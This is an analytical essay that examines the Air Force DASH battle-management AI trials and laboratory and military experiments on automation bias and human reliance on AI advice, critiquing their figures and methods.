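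*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers in DASH 1 first worked through a scenario without the new tools, then worked through similar but not identical scenarios with them. Because the tools always came second, practice may explain some of the improvement, though practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster. The sevenfold figure is for people working with the tools, but the threefold increase in valid solutions seems to be for the software's own output, so it does not show how many good decisions the teams made.

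### DASH 2: thousands of solutions

*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley), the release on DASH 2, reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. Some may have differed only in which of two identical aircraft carried the weapon, and those would not meet the doctrinal requirement that options differ significantly.

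A second set of figures comes from Major General Robert Claude, who said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from this that the software was 400 times faster per plan.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in the release that the machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. At the general's rate, people would produce about 11 options an hour, and 30 times that is about 340. Yet two of the seven software teams passed 6,000, so the average across all seven must be above 1,700. The 30-fold figure must therefore come from a different baseline or way of counting.

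The general also said that some of the machine's plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. Software can make such errors and still be "on par with human performance", because people make mistakes too, but if it produces hundreds of times as many plans at the same accuracy, it also produces hundreds of times as many bad ones. According to the release, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% in one case. At 70%, 90 of the 300 options for a problem would be invalid.

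### DASH 3: 97% against 48%

DASH 3 set broader problems, such as rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged (much like the earlier example), investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy vessel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the trial, as saying that the machines developed plans in under a minute and were "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. A reduction from 19 minutes to under one is about 95%, so the two claims probably cover different tools or parts of the work.

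The comparison sets the best tool's 97% against 48% for people in general. The scores of the other six software teams would show whether the winner was typical. The reliability of the 97% also depends on the number of plans. Both 32 viable plans out of 33 and 291 out of 300 give 97%, but the smaller sample would leave a real chance that the tool's true rate was below 90%.

In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained how the winning company had prepared. All participants received about 20 pages of material, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of weapons data. The company had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text for its software. The published time of under a minute covers generating the plans and does not appear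 to include that preparation.

The organisers deliberately made conditions difficult for the human planners. They had one hour, under pressure, to solve problems outside their normal training, using unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund said participants often forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas "the computer does not forget." That is an advantage of software, and staff in a war will also face unfamiliar problems, but 48% is a poor estimate of how an experienced planning team performs on its own subject.

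The meaning of "viable and tactically valid" is also uncertain. According to War on the Rocks, it means that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and force composition. If so, the score mainly measures feasibility, where software is strongest, and a feasible plan can still be a bad one. The releases omit who judged the plans and whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine.

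The 97% figure is also not evidence that developers had fixed the weakness from DASH 2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point, and said that this increased her trust. Her remark is consistent with the 97% figure, because a workable plan can still need finishing, and she may have used a different tool.

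Ohlund was more cautious in the interview than in the release. He said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps with a 97% success rate at each, and failures were independent, about 67% of its plans would be free of errors ($0.97^{13} \approx 0.67$).

The Air Force has since begun to combine the steps. In 2026, a larger trial called MASH joined tools from the first three sprints, according to EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, a later DASH used government-owned software that runs competing companies' tools in one environment. This should make it easier to give every tool the same data and compare all the results, including those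 of the losers.

### Language models or other algorithms

The Air Force has not named the companies behind the DASH scores or described how their tools work, although the results are often cited as evidence about generative AI. At least one participant used language models. Defense and Munitions reports that Raft demonstrated a platform at a DASH event that combined AI agents with "limited and large language models" and processed simulated radar, chat and voice. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the DASH 1 tools as "agentic AI", a label that companies also apply to systems that run mostly on conventional code.

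Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3 but remained alert to the risk, particularly with LLMs not trained in military jargon. His remark suggests that some of the tools contained LLMs, but not that the winning tool did. Its rate of 6,000 solutions an hour, or one every 0.6 seconds, suits a program that searches combinations of aircraft and weapons, though many copies of an LLM running at once could match it. The fault with the infrared weapon is also typical of an optimiser that lacks a constraint. The 97% score could therefore have come from an LLM, an optimiser, or an optimiser paired with an LLM that reads the briefing and explains the result.

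COA-GPT and the assistant that Price and colleagues tested are better evidence about LLMs because their developers published their designs. Their results are also much more modest.

### The time needed to check the options

Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check whether an option suits the target and the weather, has enough fuel and uses aircraft that still exist. Checking the 6,000 options the software produces in an hour would take 200 hours. Even the 300 options for a single problem would take ten hours.

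The DASH 2 software produced ten plans in eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to write three by hand. If an officer spends two minutes checking each of the software's plans, he finishes after about 20 minutes, four minutes later than the people did. Each plan then takes 2 minutes with the software and 5.3 minutes by hand, so the software's speed advantage falls from 400-fold to less than threefold. If the human plans also need two minutes of checking each, the advantage is about 3.6-fold.

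Often the officer needs just one good plan. If 70% of the options are valid and he checks them in random order, he will find a valid one after 1.4 checks on average, in just under three minutes. The other options then help only if the software can pick out better ones. But ranking may put faulty plans first. A program that ignores cloud can use infrared weapons against every target, so its faulty plans may appear quicker or cheaper than the sound ones.

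Reviewers also miss errors, especially subtle ones like those General Claude described. Suppose a reviewer approves every valid plan but catches only half of the invalid ones. If 70% of the plans are valid, about 18% of those he approves will be invalid ($15/85 \approx 0.18$). If 97% are valid, the figure falls to 1.5%. Software that produces fewer invalid plans therefore reduces the danger much more than faster software does. Conventional code could also test every option against fuel, range and weather before anyone sees it, leaving people to judge risk and purpose.

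### Shortening the 72-hour air tasking cycle

The DASH tools plan for minutes or hours ahead. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, one of whom saw the problem firsthand, argue for using software in the much slower 72-hour air tasking cycle. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to strike targets that his staff had already identified but that had just become urgent. A separate process handles unexpected targets, but it depends on a few aircraft held on alert and cannot absorb dozens of changes at once.

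| Stage | Hours before flights begin | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Outside the proposal |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Keep one current target list in place of separate spreadsheets and slides |
| Choice of weapons | Within 48 to 18 | Gather the data, while experienced planners make the choice |
| Allocation of aircraft | Within 48 to 18 | Calculate assignments and schedules for people to review |
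| Production of orders | 18 to 12 | Fill in refuelling times, call signs and frequencies, and generate the documents |

Machine planners may help most when a plan has to change late. Adding a target after the list closes means taking aircraft from another mission, which then affects tankers, escorts and timings throughout the plan. Human planners rarely have time to work through all these effects. Delivery companies' software makes similar changes whenever an urgent parcel arrives.

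The gain in speed is less certain. If allocation took three hours, as estimated earlier, instead of the present 12 to 18, the cycle would shorten to 57 to 63 hours at best, and the saving would be smaller where stages overlap. Larger savings would have to come from developing targets and choosing weapons, which require more judgement. The allocation estimate also draws on a 2005 dissertation, although a 2024 Air Force manual describes much the same process and timelines.

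Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard access to data as the main obstacle, and it has only partly improved. A Pentagon review called for better sharing twenty years ago. Since then, the armed forces have made good progress in sharing data on intelligence and the positions of units, but relatively little in sharing data on ammunition, spare parts, drivers and pilots. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered all parts of the department to catalogue their data and open it to others.

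Before the DASH 3 test, the winning company cleaned and reconciled about 20 pages of material. An air operations centre would need to do the same continuously with data from every squadron, while the enemy was destroying some of what the records describe.

### Smaller staffs and spare expertise

If software can draft plans in seconds, a headquarters may need fewer people. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the current staff system, which dates back about 200 years to Napoleon, is too slow, and that large central staffs are vulnerable to Chinese cyber, electronic and long-range attacks. War on the Rocks adds that a small staff can disperse more easily and needs less equipment, so it gives off fewer radio emissions that help an enemy find it. Survival is a stronger reason to cut staff than saving money, because a large staff can check plans only if its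 headquarters survives.

A smaller staff also needs less coordination between sections. If each of $n$ sections has to reconcile its work with every other, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to coordinate, or 45 for ten sections and 15 for six. But when sections merge, the software or a single officer still has to reconcile cyber operations with air defence.

The same War on the Rocks commentary replies that spare people protect a headquarters when something fails. If the network goes down or a section chief dies, someone else has to know the work. A cell cut from 2,000 people to 20, based on the claim that 20 with Maven can do the same work, would have 1% of its former workforce if Maven stopped. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge the same danger in their own proposal, warning that leaders who see fast software may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements require.

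The DASH results suggest that software can do much of the drafting. But people working outside their own field produced viable plans less than half the time, and they would probably struggle to find the flaws in a machine's plan in that field. A small staff would therefore need experts in every field its software covers, and enough of them to fill several shifts and replace casualties.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes that the Pentagon choose one headquarters as a testbed for different staff designs. A useful trial would give a large and a small staff the same tools and problems, then corrupt some of the data and cut the network partway through. The DASH trials of 2025 compared people with software while the software was working, but a headquarters also has to know how many experienced planners it needs if the software stops working.

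## Experiments on how people rely on automated advice

Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on reliance on automated advice since the 1990s. They make an aid fail at chosen moments and compare people who have it with people who don't.

### Monitoring with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported the founding experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes the design. Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while the rest had only the instruments. The researchers told all the students that the gauges were completely reliable, and warned those with the computer that it was very good but could be wrong.

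When the gauges showed a problem that the computer failed to report, the aided students missed 41% of these events, while the unaided students missed only 3% of the same ones. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, the aided students followed it about 65% of the time. Both errors are over-reliance in the strict sense, because a correct gauge was in view each time.

These rates apply only to the moments when the aid failed, so they do not show that people are better off without one. Suppose an aid misses 5% of events, like the detector in the earlier worked example, and its user responds to everything it reports. The user misses 41% of that 5%, or about 2% of all events, which is less than the 3% they would miss alone. The aid does net harm if it misses more than about 7% of events ($0.03/0.41 \approx 0.07$), or at a lower miss rate if it also gives false prompts.

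Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they had five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Officers at a headquarters may therefore sincerely report that they check the tool's answers even when they don't.

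In experiments by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, some pilots of highly automated aircraft "remembered" seeing confirming signs that had not been there. An investigator who wants to know what an officer checked before a decision should therefore look at the system's logs as well as ask the officer.

### Help with information and advice on what to do

An aid can organise information, for example by listing the aircraft at a damaged base with the state of each, or it can recommend an action, such as sending four particular aircraft. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman compared the two in a 2007 experiment in which 18 people matched targets with weapons in a simulated command task. People decided faster with reliable aids of either kind. When the more reliable aids failed, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. With the less reliable aids, both kinds of failure worsened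 performance.

One explanation is that people may notice something odd while choosing from a list, and a recommendation lets them skip that step. However, the sample was small, and not every later experiment found the same result. In one comparison of three aids that automated progressively more of a control task, automation bias was similar with all three, though people who had used the most automated aid had more trouble returning to manual work.

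LLMs blur the distinction between information and recommendations because they can give both in the same paragraph. An officer who asks which aircraft are serviceable may get the list followed by an unrequested recommendation to send four of them.

Parasuraman and Manzey argued in a 2010 review that over-reliance is largely a matter of attention. People with several tasks attend less to the one a machine seems to be handling, which is often a sensible use of limited time. The review found the effect in experts as well as novices and concluded that practice alone does not remove it. On this account, a busy watch officer whose tool has worked well for weeks is most at risk, even if he is neither lazy nor credulous.

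### An assistant that is wrong on purpose

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested reliance on an LLM in three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Participants answered seven reasoning questions designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. A well-known question of this type asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the correct answer is five cents.

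In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to a random selection of questions and the obvious wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way. Participants could ignore, question or overrule the chatbot.

| | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
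| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. They therefore consulted and followed it on about 42% of the questions where it was wrong ($0.528 \times 0.798$). Many would have got those questions wrong anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first, so the fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is the better measure of the harm.

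Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. The experiments recorded which answers people gave but not how carefully they had thought about them, so a participant who read the explanation closely and found it convincing counts the same as one who copied the number. The outcome is equally bad for an operations centre in both cases, but the remedy may differ. Telling people to think harder will not help someone who has already considered a plausible argument and accepted it.

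People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The third experiment asked about confidence after every question, and participants were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. People were right somewhat more often when they felt surer, but a commander could not use an officer's confidence to tell whether a chatbot had misled the officer.

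Participants who reported more trust in AI were much more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short test of reasoning ability were less likely to. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right, they rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, up from 20%.

The age of GPT-4o matters less here than in tests of a model's ability, because the researchers decided in advance when the model would be wrong. A newer model might make the same wrong answer more persuasive. It would also be right more often, so users would have better reason to trust it.

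### What a 30-second limit changed

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds per question and 257 people as long as they liked. The deadline did not make people follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often. Among those who consulted it, the rate was 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without. People with the limit followed its correct answers less often, at 67.4% compared with 80.3%, perhaps because some ran out of time after asking. The deadline's effect on following correct answers was not statistically significantly different from its effect on following wrong ones.

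Gupta (2026) describes the result in more alarming terms in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, writing that the odds of giving in to a wrong chatbot instead of overruling it were about three times as high with the limit. Readers could easily take this to mean that people followed wrong answers three times as often, which is impossible because they already followed about three quarters of them.

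The figure comes from a separate analysis that pools all three experiments and compares how often people followed a wrong answer with how often they rejected it and found the right one. The odds ratio was 3.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a nearly tenfold difference in the odds. The underlying percentages are easier to interpret, although those in the middle column are approximate because they are calculated from the changes that Shaw and Nave report.

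| When people consulted a wrong chatbot, they | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

With the deadline, the odds of accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and finding the right one rose from about 4 to 1 (76 to 18) to about 13 to 1 (80 to 6), mainly because correct rejections became rarer. Among people who rejected a wrong answer, about three in four found the right one without the deadline, compared with fewer than one in three with it. The 80% is higher than the 72.3% given above for the same deadline, so the two analyses seem to count some responses differently, perhaps unfinished ones.

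A deadline therefore reduced people's ability to replace a wrong answer more than their willingness to reject it. An officer with half a minute may rightly suspect that a list of nine aircraft is out of date but have no time to find out which of them can fly. His suspicion is useful only if he can act on it safely, such as by delaying the order or sending the list on marked as unchecked.

The same experiment also shows why a staff short of time would want the tool. The deadline cut the accuracy of unaided answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who used the chatbot at least twice scored 71.3% under the deadline when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot of any reliability, they would do better than unaided people as long as it was right more than about 35% of the time:

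$$0.713p + 0.121(1-p) > 0.326 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.35.$$

Without the deadline, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 45%. Time pressure lowered how good the tool had to be to be worth using, even though users corrected fewer of its errors. Both thresholds are rough, because the frequent users chose to use the chatbot and may have differed from the others in ability. The questions were also designed to be hard for unaided people, so a watch officer who is usually right without help needs a much better tool.

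### Doctors trained to question the model

Diagnosis is closer to a watch officer's work than reasoning puzzles are, because puzzles test no professional knowledge. Like watch officers, doctors combine incomplete reports into a judgement that someone will act on. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

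*Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, lists 50 participants. All had completed a training programme on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored about 85% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored about 73%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were well over 20 percentage points lower. The flawed recommendations lowered scores despite the doctors' training, but every participant had received that training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

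An earlier trial found that doctors can also make too little use of a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult cases, with or without access to an LLM. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources only, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, so those who had the model could have done much better by following it more often. Some of the gap may reflect poor prompting, because the researchers wrote the prompt when the model was tested alone, while the doctors wrote their own.

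The two trials are compatible. Doctors in the first accepted too many wrong recommendations, while those in the second made too little use of correct ones. If a headquarters responded to the first trial by telling staff to be more sceptical, they could end up underusing correct advice, as the doctors in the second trial did. Staff need to be able to tell good advice from bad, and general warnings may not teach them to do so.

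### When the pair does worse than the tool

The effect of a human check depends on how many wrong answers the user catches and how many right ones he rejects. Let the tool be right with probability $r$. The user catches a share $c$ of its errors and replaces them with correct answers. He also rejects a share $f$ of its correct answers and replaces them with wrong ones. The pair is then right with probability

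$$A = r(1-f) + (1-r)c.$$

If the tool is right 90% of the time, and the user catches a quarter of its errors but rejects 5% of its correct answers, the pair is right $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 88\%$ of the time. This is two percentage points lower than the tool alone. The user is five times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, but accuracy still falls because right answers are nine times as common.

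| Tool alone | Pair, with the same user | Highest share of correct answers he can reject without lowering the score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 88% | 2.8% |
| 97% | 93% | 0.8% |

The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. If a tool is right 97% of the time, a user who rejects 5% of its correct answers will lower the score even if he catches every error. In the Air Force's DASH trials, the best planning tool scored 97% and people scored 48%, so human reviewers might well reject more good plans than bad ones.

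Real behaviour can be close to the example. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they consulted and 7.3% of the right ones. At those rates, a person using a tool that was right 90% of the time would be right about 85% of the time, assuming that people who rejected a wrong answer always found a right one and people who rejected a right answer always chose a wrong one. People would probably behave differently with a better tool, so the 85% figure is only a rough indication of the size of the problem.

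But the score counts all errors equally, and in an operations centre some errors do more harm than others. In 1,000 answers, the tool alone makes 100 errors. When a user checks the answers, 75 of those errors get through and he adds 45 by rejecting correct answers. Checking is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one ($45/25 = 1.8$). For a proposed strike, accepting a wrong answer might mean hitting a hospital, while rejecting a right one might mean losing a chance to hit a launcher, and many commanders would put the ratio far above 1.8. For a routine list of spare parts, it may be lower. If the officer telephones the squadron whenever he doubts an answer, a needless rejection causes only a ten-minute delay, which strengthens the case for checking.

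Experiments on many other tasks show a similar pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' $g$ = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would score at about the 41st percentile of results for the better partner alone.

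Martech Zone, a marketing website, wrongly reported this finding as showing that people and AI together do worse than either alone. In the worked example, an officer who scored 70% without the tool would score 88% with it, a gain of 18 points. The meta-analysis would still count this as a loss, because the tool alone scores 90%. A headquarters that cannot legally or sensibly let the tool decide alone should compare the pair with the officer alone, and on that comparison the tool may be a clear success.

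The average also hides large differences between tasks. According to MIT Sloan, where the research took place, combinations of people and AI did best where people alone outperformed the AI alone and where the task was to create something. Going by the formula, one reason for the first result may be that a weaker tool makes more errors for a competent user to catch. People who are better than the tool at a task are also likely to be better at recognising when it is wrong. Decision tasks, such as the company's security verdicts or an officer's choice of aircraft, tended to show losses, while drafting is closer to the creative tasks that showed more promise. That fits the earlier finding that analysts wrote better shift summaries with an LLM's help than the LLM wrote alone.

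Vaccaro and colleagues included studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so most of the experiments must have used other kinds of AI, such as classifiers that give a label and a score. An LLM can explain its answer and respond to questions, which could help users find its errors or persuade them to drop a correct objection. The average loss in these experiments is therefore a poor estimate of how a particular pairing of staff and tool will perform, but it is a reason to test each pairing.

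### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most participants in these experiments were students, paid volunteers or professionals working on invented cases. Watch officers know their own work better than a student knows a simulator, so they can notice errors that an outsider would miss. But the pilots and doctors still followed wrong advice despite years of training. Laboratory tasks also make checking unusually easy. Skitka's students could check advice against gauges they knew to be perfect, whereas an officer at a damaged base has to work out whether to believe a database or a chat message that contradicts it.

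Operations centres are staffed by teams, but a second person may not reduce these errors. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found no measurable difference between two-person crews and people working alone in how often they missed events or followed wrong directives. The crews would have done better if their members' errors had been independent, since two people who each overlook 41% of the events an aid fails to report would then both overlook only about 17%. Perhaps each member relied on the other to check, or both relied on the same aid. A larger staff with separate duties and separate sources of information might do better, since its members would have less reason to make the same mistake.

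The stakes also differ. In the Wharton experiments, a wrong answer cost a participant at most a 20-cent bonus and an entry in a $20 lottery. An officer whose mistake could kill his colleagues has a far stronger reason to check. But the evidence that pressure from above makes people check more is weak. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be held accountable, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

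Failures are also far more common in the laboratory than they should be in service. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and half of the cases in one group of the doctors' trial contained errors. Researchers make errors frequent because an experiment with one error in a hundred answers would need a huge number of participants. Frequent errors give people many chances to become suspicious, so these experiments may understate over-reliance on a tool that rarely fails. They may also miss the opposite reaction, since Shaw and Nave cite earlier research in which people used an algorithm less after seeing it err. An officer who sees a striking failure after months of good service could stop using a tool that still performs better than he does.

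Suppose an officer receives 30 answers a shift and 1% of them are wrong. He will meet an error about once every three shifts. If he catches a quarter of the errors, he will notice one about every 13 shifts, or once in 400 answers. Unless someone tells him about the errors he misses, the tool will seem to make only a quarter as many errors as it does.

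## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Few researchers have tested how soldiers or officer cadets respond to automated advice, and their results seem to conflict. American cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. Israeli personnel trusted a targeting system less than they trusted human intelligence officers, and Australian cadets showed no measurable response to computer labels on a video. The researchers measured reliance in different ways, which explains much of the disagreement.

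### Identifying aircraft with a human or machine adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides a civilian baseline from a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds each. In most test rounds, they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in training.

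Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected switching to depend on people's background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They argued that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate their understanding of it, and people who know a lot judge it more soberly. The results appear to fit this argument. The predicted rate of switching after machine advice rises from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then falls to 16% at the top.

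The fall at the top is less secure than these figures suggest. The predictions come from a regression in which the probability of switching, $p$, depends on the index, $x$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + 1.289x - 1.547x^2,$$

where $a$ stands for everything else in the model. The curve peaks at $x \approx 0.42$ and reaches 16% only at $x = 1$. But the average respondent scored 0.23 and the highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%. By this formula, the respondents with the most AI background would switch about as often as those with none.

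A switch can also be the right choice, as when a person misidentifies an aircraft and then accepts a correct recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn give better evidence on this for respondents who had done poorly during practice, comparing switches from a wrong answer to a right one with switches the other way. The share from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, which suggests that experience with AI helps people choose which advice to accept.

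The survey provides little evidence about the effect of deadlines. Respondents switched after machine advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also had more heavily obscured pictures and always came last.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

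The main comparison covers the five easier rounds, in which people could check the picture against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds with a machine adviser, and the public in 9.0%. These rates are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI, are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). On either measure, cadets made this commission error less than half as often as the public.

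Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and West Point's teaching on AI explain the difference, and that cadets have a strong incentive to learn because they expect to use such tools in combat. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this. Their regression gives little support to the explanation based on AI knowledge. Cadets had a much higher average AI background score than the public (0.41 compared with 0.25), but the score did not predict who followed wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn's formula would put the average cadet almost exactly at the score where switching peaks, although the two studies weight the index slightly differently.

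A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the adviser's. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in ways the regression did not adjust for. The public came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used an LLM.

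Cadets paid more attention than the public to how much testing the adviser had supposedly had. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as "extensively" tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training, while the public switched in between 11% and 12% either way. Trusting a tested tool more is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. An officer who relies on a supplier's unverified claim of extensive testing is in the same position as the cadets.

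Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that both groups discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The aversion figures are probably much too high. The 516 cadet rounds counted as aversion are about as many as all the cadets' easier rounds with a machine adviser ($236 \times 5 \times 0.44 \approx 519$), so they must include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the cadet.

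If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, cadets received correct advice 258 times. They were right 77% of the time in practice, and at that rate they would have disagreed with correct advice in only about 59 rounds, yet the paper counts 229 cases of aversion. In most of these cases, cadets must have given the right answer, had it confirmed by the advice and kept their answer. They may have made more mistakes under the time limit, but they would have had to be wrong almost 90% of the time to produce 229 real rejections. The similar figures for the two groups therefore do not show that cadets were as averse to good advice as the public.

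News coverage also made the adviser in the experiment sound more like an LLM than it was. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) calls the adviser a "chatbot" and refers to "the tool's own confidence indicators". The adviser was a single sentence identifying the aircraft as friendly or enemy, and the confidence indicator was another sentence about its testing. Participants could not ask it questions, and it gave no reasons. The headline overstates the findings, because the researchers did not compare cadets with and without the training. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

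### Decisions to use force

*Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*) has the largest military sample. It reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the scenario involved high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). Adding explanations reduced the aversion.

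Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The difference was largest when expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

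On their project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, Shereshevky, Gross and Shandler asked whether personnel would defer to a machine because it seems objective or prefer human analysts because of doubts about the machine's limits and about who is accountable. Their design is much closer to real targeting than an aircraft quiz is. The results are evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes.

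Officers who prefer human sources can still trust a machine too much. Suppose they approve 90 of 100 strikes proposed by people and 80 of 100 proposed by a machine. By this measure they are averse to the machine, but if 30 of its proposals are mistaken, they have approved at least ten bad strikes. The lower approval rate is an error only if the machine's information was at least as good as the human officers' information.

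Press reports from Gaza described operators taking only seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think these reports are probably wrong. The experiments cannot show whether the reports are accurate, because people who know they are being studied may take more care than they would during a campaign.

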